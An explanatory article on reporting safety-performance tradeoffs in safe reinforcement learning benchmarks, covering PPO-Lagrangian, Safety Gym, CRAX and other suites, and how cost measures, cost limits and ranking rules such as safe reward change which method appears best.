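# Reporting safety-performance tradeoffs honestly in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

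## Constrained reinforcement learning and how a benchmark result is made

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, which might control a simulated robot, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises when something unsafe happens, such as the robot hitting an obstacle. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a fixed limit. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared collections of simulated tasks, and usually publish the results as a table with reward and cost columns.

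Here are two rows of such a table, with made-up numbers:

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21.0 | 31 |
| B | 14.5 | 24 |

Method A earns about 45% more reward than B, but B has fewer accidents, so which is better depends on how many accidents per attempt are acceptable. If the limit is 25, only B qualifies. If it is 35, both qualify and A wins on reward. If it is 20, neither qualifies. This comparison takes the four reward and accident figures at face value, but they depend on choices about how to count an accident, when to stop training and how often to repeat the experiment.

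### Return, cost and feasibility

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a time limit or a failure. At each step t the agent receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. Adding up the rewards over the episode gives the return, and adding up the costs gives the episode's cost. Since episodes vary by chance, the quantities of interest are the expected values:

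$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the formal problem of making the first as large as possible while holding the second down:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

The number d is the cost limit, the largest average cost at which a policy still counts as safe. A person picks it, and the mathematics doesn't favour any particular value. Its meaning depends on how the costs are added up. Theoretical definitions of the CMDP often use a discount factor to give later rewards and costs less weight, while benchmark tables usually report plain sums. An agent that incurs 0.025 of cost per step for 1,000 steps has a plain cost of 25 and, with a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a discounted cost of about 2.5.

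A policy is feasible if its true expected cost is at or below d. Researchers can't observe the true expected cost, so they estimate it by running the policy for some number of episodes and taking the average. A table can therefore show only that a policy was measured feasible. Method B's average of 24 might well come from a policy whose true cost is 26.

One comparison needs no limit at all. A result dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and strictly better on one of them. A third method with a return of 13 and a cost of 26 would lose to B on both counts, and no choice of d could rescue it. But neither A nor B dominates the other, and that is the usual situation when two reasonable methods meet. (Engineers call the set of undominated results a Pareto front.)

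In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward and maximising the difference. First, a designer can't tell before training which penalty will meet a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty eventually produces a safe policy, it doesn't guarantee safety during training. They also argued that safety requirements have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost don't make the system usefully safer. The hard limit in the CMDP rests on this last premise, which is more plausible when the cost measures damage to furniture than when it measures injuries to people. An average cost can also hide a few terrible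 episodes among many clean ones.

### PPO-Lagrangian

The standard baseline in this field is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, is a widely used training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, clipping its objective so that a single update has little to gain from moving the policy far. Plain PPO ignores cost. The Lagrangian version puts return and cost into one objective,

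$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost. The algorithm adjusts λ as training goes on. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, averages their costs to estimate J_C, and then sets

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

with η a small step size. Next comes the policy update. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates how much the action raised the return compared with what the policy would normally get, makes the same estimate for cost, and subtracts λ times the cost estimate from the return estimate. PPO then makes the actions with high combined scores more likely, and the cycle starts again.

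Suppose d = 25 and η = 0.01. A batch with an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and a batch with an average cost of 5 lowers it by 0.2, though never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises when cost is over the limit and can fall once the policy is comfortably under it. Implementations differ slightly. The version in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) takes the mean cost of the episodes completed in one training epoch, subtracts d, and passes the difference to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size.

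The update leaves λ unchanged only when J_C equals d, or when λ is zero and the cost is below d anyway, in which case the limit isn't restricting the policy. Otherwise, λ rises while cost is above d, until the policy changes to reduce it, and falls while cost is below d, which lets PPO accept more risk for higher return. The method therefore steers cost towards d itself, not towards zero or a safe distance below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the cost limit as a setpoint, a control engineering term for a target value, like the temperature set on a thermostat. When PPO-Lagrangian works as designed on a task where the limit matters, its measured cost should be close to d, with a little noise putting it on one side or the other.

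Cost does not settle smoothly at the limit d, because the update to λ accumulates past gaps between cost and d. λ keeps rising while cost is above d, so it peaks just as cost comes down to the limit. By then λ is too high, and cost drops well below d. As λ slowly falls, the policy takes more risk and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the tasks they tried. Raising η made the swings smaller, but very large values also lowered the return because λ jumped between extremes. Their modified update also adjusts λ in response to the current gap and any rise in cost, which damped the swings with much less loss of return. Without this change, the cost reported in a table depends partly on where in the cycle training stopped.

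### Safety Gym and its ranking rule

OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, made PPO-Lagrangian a standard baseline. It has 18 constrained tasks, each combining one of three simulated robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) with one of three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box) at one of two densities of hazards. The layout changes at random every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. Each step has a cost of 1 if there is an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so a feasible policy may act unsafely on up to 2.5% of its steps on average.

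Ray and colleagues proposed three metrics: the average return, the average cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. They included the cost rate because an agent that learns in the real world does damage while it learns. They acknowledged as a weakness that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as one whose cost stays constant.

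They ranked agents by two rules. Any agent that fails the constraint is strictly worse than any agent that meets it. Between two agents that both meet it, one dominates if it is strictly better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. They presented these as common rules that guided their discussion and said other rules would suit other situations.

Tasks differ in scale, so they divided each result by what unconstrained PPO achieved on the same task:

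$$\bar J_R=\frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_C=\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d}$$

(The actual formula also has a tiny floor in the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) The second quantity is the normalised violation. If PPO's cost on some task is 75, an agent with a cost of 26.3 gets a violation of 1.3/50, or 0.026. Averaged over all 18 tasks and three seeds per task (a seed is the number that sets the random choices of one complete training run), the results, from the highest return to the lowest, were:

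| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO is an earlier algorithm related to PPO. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a form of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at every update instead of carrying λ over from the last one. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who had co-written the original CPO paper, concluded that CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. They called this surprising.

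CPO earned more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian but violated the constraint more, so neither dominates the other. PPO-Lagrangian comes out ahead because infeasible agents rank last. If agents are instead scored by return minus w times violation, the order depends on w. With w = 1, PPO-Lagrangian gets 0.214 and CPO gets 0.191. With w = 0.9, PPO-Lagrangian gets 0.217 and CPO gets 0.250. The order flips at a weight of about 0.96, and the experiments give no reason to prefer a weight above or below that.

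The averages for each robot show the rule's effect more clearly. On the Point tasks, CPO matched unconstrained PPO's return (1.005) with about a third of its constraint violation (0.353), while PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.348 and a violation of 0.054. Someone who could accept occasional contact might reasonably prefer the CPO agent. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian learned essentially nothing useful, with an average return of 0.0, yet the rule still ranks it above CPO, which had a return of 0.552. CPO also did poorly on safety there, since its violation of 1.065 was higher than unconstrained PPO's.

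The rule was also less strict in practice than it sounds. PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 is above zero, but Ray and colleagues accepted averages "within noise of zero". They had little choice, because the formula cuts off at zero. A run with a cost of 20 can't cancel out a run with a cost of 30, so a method that steers towards d will show a small positive violation even if its average cost is exactly 25. Ray and colleagues therefore had to judge how much violation to treat as noise, using three seeds.

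Among the near-feasible methods, TRPO-Lagrangian had a better return and final violation than PPO-Lagrangian, but its cost rate during training was higher (0.265 against 0.245). The paper's definition of dominance uses cost rate, so neither method dominates the other. If it used final violation instead, TRPO-Lagrangian would dominate.

### Safety-Gymnasium, DSRL and CRAX

Most of the evidence about such tables comes from three later benchmarks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on software that was still maintained, added robots and tasks (including running tasks with a speed limit), and came with a library of 16 algorithms. It reports cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, so 1.00 is exactly the limit.

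DSRL is a suite for offline learning, in which the agent never acts during training and learns from recordings of other agents. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected more than 75,000 episodes across 38 tasks. Each figure in their main table is an average over three cost limits, 20 evaluation episodes and three seeds. They rank safety compliance above return.

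*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the three and runs its simulations on graphics processors. It compares seven safe methods, plus unconstrained PPO for reference, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Each training run lasted 500 million steps with d = 25. Most results use ten seeds, and each final policy was evaluated over 128 episodes. The evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and the paper estimates that the same work in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

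On CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian often keeps its average cost close to the limit. The average was 24.9 on the easiest level of Point Goal, a navigation task, and 23.9, 24.9 and 23.1 on the three levels of Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to avoid hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues varied general training settings, such as the learning rate, on Point Goal, the cost stayed between 23.3 and 25.0.

On other tasks, PPO-Lagrangian ended well below the cost limit. At the easiest level of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, this is because even unconstrained PPO stayed under the limit, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0. Humanoid Velocity is harder to explain. At its easiest level, PPO had a cost of 1,153, while PPO-Lagrangian finished at 12.0, less than half the limit. λ may have risen so high during the early violations that it never came back down, or the policy may have settled into a slow gait.

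Results in Safety-Gymnasium scatter more widely. Ji and colleagues measured PPO-Lagrangian's cost at 1.50 times the limit on one navigation task and 0.39 times on another, or 37.5 and just under 10 in raw cost. They connect the oscillation to the randomness of the navigation tasks, and they found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did both far above the limit and far below it. So cost tends to land near d, but noise in the task can easily move it far from there.

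### From training to a table row

Between the simulator and the printed 0.24, Ray and colleagues made a series of choices that another team could have made differently. They decided what to count as unsafe and to average it over episodes. They set the cost limit, and they tuned each class of algorithm by hand until its performance was reasonable, warning readers not to take the result as the best each one could do. They took their numbers from the end of training, so the checkpoint, meaning the saved copy of the policy that stands for the run, was the last one. They trained with three seeds. Then they boiled 18 tasks down to one line. Tomilin and colleagues went through the same sequence seven years later and agreed with them on only some of it:

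| Choice | Safety Gym | CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | Mean cost per episode, plus cost rate over training | Mean cost per episode, plus excess cost during training in a separate analysis |
| Cost limit | 25 | 25, with 15 and 35 in a side experiment |
| Tuning | By hand, for each class of algorithm | PPO settings from an existing library, with sweeps on three tasks |
| Checkpoint | End of training | End of training |
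| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Summary | Mean of PPO-normalised scores over 18 tasks | Number of tasks won, and share of tasks with cost below 25 |

Even the last row can change which method wins. CRAX has 24 combinations of task and difficulty. P3O, a method that keeps raising its penalty while the agent violates the constraint, had the highest return among safe methods in 8 of them, more than any other method, and PPO-Lagrangian had the highest in 2. But PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost below 25 in 96% of the combinations, the highest share of any method, compared with 71% for P3O.

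## Ways of measuring safety and what each one hides

Safety Gym and CRAX both report cost as the mean per episode. This is the natural choice, since the constraint in a CMDP is a limit on expected cost. But very different patterns of behaviour can have the same mean, and a different safety measure can rank the same methods differently.

### Four numbers from one set of episodes

Suppose a researcher has trained a policy, run it for N episodes and written down their costs, C₁ to C_N. Four common measures start from that list:

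| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | Does the policy meet the limit on average? |
| Violation rate at level k | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i>k]$ | How often does an episode cost more than k? |
| Tail cost | Mean of the N/10 largest costs | How bad are the worst 10% of episodes? |
| Violation size | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\,C_i-d)$ | How far over the limit do episodes go, on average? |

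(The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Tail cost also goes by the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and the 10% is a convention.)

Suppose three policies each run for 100 episodes with a cost limit of d = 25. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10. Policy Z has a cost of 26 in every episode.

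| | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Violation rate at d | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Violation rate at zero | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Tail cost | 20 | 200 | 26 |
| Violation size | 0 | 17.5 | 1 |

Policies A and B have the same average cost of 20. PPO-Lagrangian lowers λ for both, because its update uses only the average cost over a batch. This is fine if cost represents wear on a gearbox, but if a cost of 200 means a serious crash, B is a much worse policy, and a table of averages doesn't show this.

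The violation rate separates A from B, but which one looks safer depends on the level above which an episode counts as a violation. With the level at d, A never violates and B violates in a tenth of its episodes, whereas with the level at zero, A violates in every episode and B still in only a tenth. A violation rate is therefore of little use without a stated level. It also ignores the size of a violation. Policy Z, which always exceeds the limit by 1, has ten times the violation rate of B.

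Violation size also depends on the order of averaging. The formula that Ray and colleagues used for Safety Gym averages the costs first and then subtracts d, so B's clean episodes offset its high-cost ones and its violation is zero. Averaging the amount by which each episode's cost exceeds d, as in the table above, gives 17.5.

Tail cost seems well suited to catching a policy like B, but it discards 90% of the data. If each of B's episodes has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, an evaluation of 20 episodes, as in DSRL, has about a 12% chance of containing no bad episodes, which would make the measured tail cost zero. With CRAX's 128 episodes, that chance is negligible.

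Real policies of both kinds exist. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduces Circle2D, a small task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden region. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The paper reports each trained policy's average cost and its average over the costlier half of 100 episodes. On level 2, TRPO-Lagrangian's two averages were both 9.00, so every episode cost about the same, as with policy A. On level 0, its average was 11.61 overall and 23.23 over the costlier half. That half can average twice the overall figure only if the other half costs nothing, so this policy was closer to B.

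Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework extends beyond limits on average cost to limits on the probability of a high-cost episode or on the tail cost. Training a method to limit average cost does not specifically limit its tail cost, so a low tail cost from such a method is partly luck.

The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, modified the update to λ so that it estimates and cancels disturbances in the cost. They report that the change cut violations by up to 74%, the size of violations by 89% and average cost by 67%. Suppose a baseline costs 35 in every episode and a new method costs 26, with a limit of d = 25. Average cost has fallen by 26% and violation size by 90% (from 10 to 1), but the violation rate is still 100%. An abstract that reported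 only the first two figures would omit the fact that the new method still breaks the limit in every episode.

### Cost during training

Safety Gym measures accidents during training with the cost rate ρ_c, the total cost divided by the number of training steps. Ray and colleagues expected some readers to disagree with this choice and gave several reasons for it. A lower cost rate directly means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. It counts all costs, including those below the limit d, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. It is also easy to check against d, since multiplying ρ_c by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. With 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, a run passes if its cost rate is at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues also wanted the measure to cover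 everything the agent did during training, rather than its behaviour in separate test episodes.

One acknowledged weakness of cost rate is that it hides how costs vary during training. Suppose every episode in one run has a cost of 25, while another run spends half its training at a cost of 0 per episode and half at 50. With 1,000-step episodes, both have a cost rate of 0.025, though few people would call them equally safe. A very long run can also hide high early costs, because later steps with lower costs bring down the average.

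Tomilin and colleagues used a measure for CRAX that does separate these two runs. Their cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\;\hat C(t)-d\big)\,dt,$$

where T₀ and T₁ are the start and end of training and Ĉ(t) is the policy's measured cost per episode after t steps. The result is the average excess over the limit, as a fraction of the limit. The steady run gets 0 and the swinging run gets 0.5.

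But the measure ignores differences in cost below the limit. An agent with a cost of 24 throughout training gets the same zero as one that never touches anything, the kind of insensitivity Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid. Because Ĉ(t) is an average over episodes, an agent that behaved like policy B throughout training would also get zero.

Tomilin and colleagues computed cumulative violation for four methods on the easiest level of each CRAX task: PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID (the variant that also responds to the current gap and to rises in cost), P3O, and FOCOPS, which bounds expected cost while limiting how far each update can move the policy. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must run without breaking a speed limit, all four finished with a cost below the limit of 25, so a table of final costs would show no violations. During training, however, every method except FOCOPS exceeded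 that limit. P3O's excess averaged more than 25 over the whole of training, so its typical cost was more than double the limit.

FOCOPS doesn't deserve much credit for its clean record, since it barely learned to do the task.

P3O had the highest cumulative violation on all the other tasks except Point Circle. It was also the fastest learner on average. Tomilin and colleagues measured speed by the area under the reward curve, scaled so that a method that reached the best final reward immediately would get about 1. P3O got 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PPO-PID 0.48. P3O's speed may have come partly from taking more risks early on, although four methods are too few to establish that. The comparison between PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID is more useful to someone who plans to train on a physical robot. They differed little at the end of training, but PPO-PID violated the limit less on every task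 where either of them violated it at all.

This comparison does not distinguish the methods on every task. No method ever exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, where even plain PPO ends up within it. All four methods exceeded it noticeably on Point Push and Point Circle.

Eckel and colleagues wanted to measure how long each violation lasts. They illustrate this with two paths through Circle2D that have similar total costs. On one, the agent spends 8 steps in a row inside the forbidden region, and on the other it never spends more than 3 in a row. They argue that a long violation does more harm than several brief ones, and that the agent learns more from the brief ones about where the boundary lies.

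Their metric is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, and the calculation goes like this:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout (a batch of training episodes), keep the largest of these values.
3. Within each third of training, average the worst 10% of the rollout values.

In a 50-step episode, the two paths above would contribute 0.16 and 0.06. (The size of the batch matters here, because a maximum over ten episodes is usually larger than a maximum over one. In these experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected ten episodes per epoch, and the methods that learn from stored experience collected one.)

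On level 1 of Circle2D, EMCC and final cost rank three algorithms in opposite orders. SAC-Lagrangian, which combines λ with an algorithm that learns from stored experience, ended with a cost of 3.32, inside the limit of 5. CPO ended at 6.98 and TRPO-Lagrangian at 9.39. But in the middle third of training, SAC-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.63, against 0.44 for CPO and 0.22 for TRPO-Lagrangian. So the algorithm with the safest final policy had the longest violations during training. These are averages over only three seeds.

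TRPO-Lagrangian's low EMCC values show that the metric is useful alongside the cost rate but misleading on its own. Eckel and colleagues observed that on levels 1 to 3 the agent ignored the forbidden region and drove straight through it. On levels 2 and 3, its final policy had a cost of 9 in every episode. Nine steps out of 50 is 0.18, which is close to its EMCC over the last two thirds of training (0.18 on level 2 and 0.19 on level 3). Those were the lowest values of any method. SAC-LB, which replaces λ with a barrier that penalises the agent as it nears the limit, finished with zero cost on both levels but had an EMCC above 0.5. EMCC therefore ranked TRPO-Lagrangian as safest even though it broke the limit in every test episode, because its violations were short. The cost rate ranks the two methods correctly, at 0.21 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.11 for SAC-LB on both levels.

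More recent work also measures recovery. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, report the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds d, the number of epochs a method needs to get back under the limit after crossing it, and how much return it keeps while doing so. They count violations only after the first 30% of training, which makes sense for judging whether a method has stabilized. But this leaves out the period that probably matters most for measuring harm during learning, since Eckel and colleagues found that the longest violations of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO typically came early.

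### Agents that are safe because they do little

A robot that stands still rarely hits anything, so it would get a perfect or near-perfect result on every measure described so far. Standing still is also often much easier to learn than driving carefully. In an early example, the Doggo agents in Safety Gym met the limit more closely than CPO while achieving nothing.

A clearer case comes from *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, in which Tetteh and Fleming tested a change to PPO-Lagrangian on MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They gave the agent a small bonus reward whenever CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, judged the scene to fit a description of good driving. They set d at 25 and called an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 4d, or 100. On the Hard setting, with dense traffic and a large map, they trained each method ten times and tested each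 policy for 50 episodes:

| | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe rate | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Violation rate at d | 39.2% | 26.0% |
| Average cost | 149.8 | 105.1 |
| Average return | −653 | −468 |
| Cost-free episodes with return below 20 | 5.2% | 28.6% |

The first four rows all favour the new method, but both policies are far from feasible, which readers could easily miss if they saw only the catastrophe rates. The last row suggests that in more than a quarter of its episodes the car with the CLIP bonus hit nothing because it hardly drove. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten runs. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that passive behaviour might explain part of the improvement.

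By a rough calculation, about half of the apparent safety gain disappears when idle episodes are excluded. Idle episodes have zero cost, so none of them can be catastrophes. Among the remaining episodes, the catastrophe rate is 31.6/94.8, or about 33%, for PPO-Lagrangian and 19.4/71.4, or about 27%, for the new method. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. This isn't a clean comparison, because it selects episodes by how they turned out, and some of the excluded ones may have been cases of sensible caution. The original gap was also only somewhat larger than the differences between repeats of the same method.

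On MetaDrive, the return column does not expose idle agents. The average returns were hundreds of points below zero, so a car that goes nowhere and finishes near zero raises the average. Across 36 runs, the correlation between return and cost was −0.995, so the return column added almost no information to the cost column.

Tetteh and Fleming found an even more extreme case on FormulaOne, a racing task in Safety-Gymnasium with seven stages. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy, constrained or unconstrained, completed a stage. On the version with the most obstacles near the checkpoints, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and the PID variant all finished training with average costs between 20.9 and 23.0, which counted as feasible. But their returns were between 0.13 and 0.24, while unconstrained PPO reached 1.2 to 1.5. Lower cost here mostly reflected less progress along the track. Across the averages of six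 groups of runs, cost and progress had a correlation of 0.99, though two high-cost groups account for much of that.

In the same experiments, one set of runs with the CLIP bonus logged an average return of 31.8 during training, but the return was 0.06 in test episodes without the bonus. A method that adds its own bonus to the reward can therefore appear to work when it achieves almost nothing on the original task, unless the paper reports the return from that task.

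### Safe reward

One response is to combine return and safety, so that an agent gets credit only for what it achieves safely. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, propose a pair of metrics for this. Safety probability is the share of episodes with zero cost, or one minus the violation rate at zero. Safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every unsafe episode to zero:

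$$\text{safe reward}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\cdot\mathbf{1}[C_i=0],$$

where R_i is the return of episode i. Wagner and colleagues designed these metrics for settings in which any cost at all is a catastrophe, such as a robot colliding with a person. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available and uses the remaining freedom to improve the return.

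On tasks where useful behaviour earns a positive return, safe reward gives low scores to both reckless and idle agents. An agent that stands still has a return near zero, so its safe reward is also near zero. Reckless agents lose most of their score. On the hardest version of Point Goal in Safety-Gymnasium, the CUP method had the highest raw return, 7.2, but only 15% of its episodes incurred no cost, so its safe reward was 0.95.

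But a high enough return can make up for a lot of unsafe episodes. These are the results for two other methods on the same task:

| | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |

Safe reward is the safety probability multiplied by the average return in safe episodes. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward even though two thirds of its episodes were unsafe, because it was safe half as often as SB-TRPO but earned more than twice as much in its safe episodes. Hardly anyone would accept that tradeoff for a robot working next to people. Wagner and colleagues guard against it by reporting safety probability alongside safe reward, and by considering a method for the best safe reward only if at least half of its episodes were safe. That rule excludes FOCOPS here, but the 50% cut-off is another number that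 someone has to choose.

Safe reward can also mislead when returns are negative, because replacing an unsafe episode's negative return with zero raises the average. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian had a raw return of −0.47 and a safe reward of −0.29, so its unsafe episodes improved its score. On Point Goal, CPO kept 86% of its episodes free of cost and got a safe reward of −1.3. An agent that was unsafe in every episode would have scored higher, with zero. On a task like MetaDrive Hard, where average returns are in the negative hundreds, safe reward would favour a car that never moved or one that crashed every time.

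Safe reward also treats all unsafe episodes alike. Suppose policies A and B from the start of this section both earn a return of 10 in every episode. A has a cost of 20 in every episode, so its safe reward is 0. B has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest, so its safe reward is 9. Ranking B above A is right if any cost is a catastrophe. But if the cost counts steps spent inside a marked zone, as it does in much of Safety-Gymnasium, many people would prefer A.

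Counting completed tasks avoids the problem with negative returns. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, argue for two such metrics, Safe Goal Count and Average Safe Goal Rate, because each gives a single number that is easy to interpret. These metrics suit their test task, a maze with an exit, better than they suit a running task with no finish line. For a running task, distance travelled can serve the same purpose if it has its own column next to return and cost. Path length and stages completed showed that the FormulaOne cars were making no progress.

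## How the cost limit decides which method wins

After choosing a safety measure, a team must still choose the cost limit d. Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX both kept Safety Gym's value of 25, but a different value can change which method wins, even if every method trains perfectly.

### One limit tests one point on a curve

Imagine training a method many times with a different cost limit each time, then plotting the return it reaches against the cost it incurs. The result is a curve, R(C). In principle it never falls as the limit loosens, because any policy that is feasible at a strict limit is also feasible at a looser one. A comparison at d = 25 looks at each method's curve in a single place, and two curves can cross. Here are made-up returns for two methods:

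| | d = 10 | d = 25 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Method Y | 7 | 15.5 | 22 |

A paper that tested only d = 10 would correctly report that X earns about 70% more than Y at that limit, while a paper that tested only d = 50 would correctly report that Y earns 38% more than X at that one.

The local slope of the curve, dR/dC, is the return an agent loses for each unit by which the limit tightens. X loses 0.04 of return per unit between limits of 50 and 25, and 0.2 per unit, five times as much, between 25 and 10.

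This price has a direct link to λ. With λ held fixed, training maximises R(C) − λ(C − d). If the curve is smooth and flattens out as cost rises, the maximum is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dC}-\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dR}{dC}=\lambda.$$

The agent therefore accepts more cost as long as each extra unit adds more than λ to the return, and stops when it adds exactly λ.

A cost limit is binding if the agent could earn more reward without it. If the best unconstrained policy on a task has a cost of 60, only limits below 60 are binding. At a limit of 60 or above, safety requires no loss of reward, so PPO-Lagrangian should behave like plain PPO, and a comparison shows only which method is better at earning reward. If the limit is so strict that no method learns anything useful within it, the ranking depends on small differences between poor results.

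Methods like PPO-Lagrangian are trained to meet the cost limit d, which is also the threshold for passing in the results table. Applying a different threshold to existing results requires no retraining, but retraining is the only way to find out how the methods would have performed if they had been trained for the new limit.

### Three ways of setting λ, compared at two limits

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, using eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) use the Point robot. In the other four, a simulated body (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) has to run forward without breaking a speed limit.

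For each task they first trained PPO with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, and used the average returns and costs to estimate the curve R(C). From the curve they read off the λ that should produce a cost equal to the limit. Then they compared three methods at two limits per task:

- PPO with λ fixed at that value
- PPO-Lagrangian
- the PID variant of PPO-Lagrangian

The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the Point tasks and 25 and 400 for the running tasks. Every setting had ten seeds, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. Returns and costs are averages over the last 5% of training.

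The curves have quite different shapes. On Circle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again. A limit of 25 therefore falls in a cheap region on Circle and at the edge of an expensive one on Hopper. The fixed λ needed to hit a limit of 25 also varied, from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. (These values aren't prices in the sense above, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the updates so that return and cost pull equally hard at λ = 1.)

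On Circle, the winner depends on the limit. The best feasible method is the fixed λ at d = 10 and PID at d = 25. The running tasks show how such changes come about. In this table, each cell gives the return with the cost in brackets, and bold marks the highest return among methods whose average cost was within the limit:

| Task | d | Fixed λ | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | **1,683 (24.5)** | 1,444 (26.6) |
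| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | **1,713 (347.5)** |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | **3,128 (22.6)** | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410.2) | **3,400 (381.7)** | 4,089 (417.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | **2,965 (16.8)** |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | **4,089 (283.8)** | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | **3,332 (18.6)** |
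| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | **2,727 (323.5)** | 2,204 (376.7) |

The winner changes between the two limits on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Button and Push, and stays the same only on Walker2d. On Goal, no method's average cost was within the limit at d = 25, so there is no winner to compare. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no way of setting λ is consistently best and that the ranking depends strongly on the limit.

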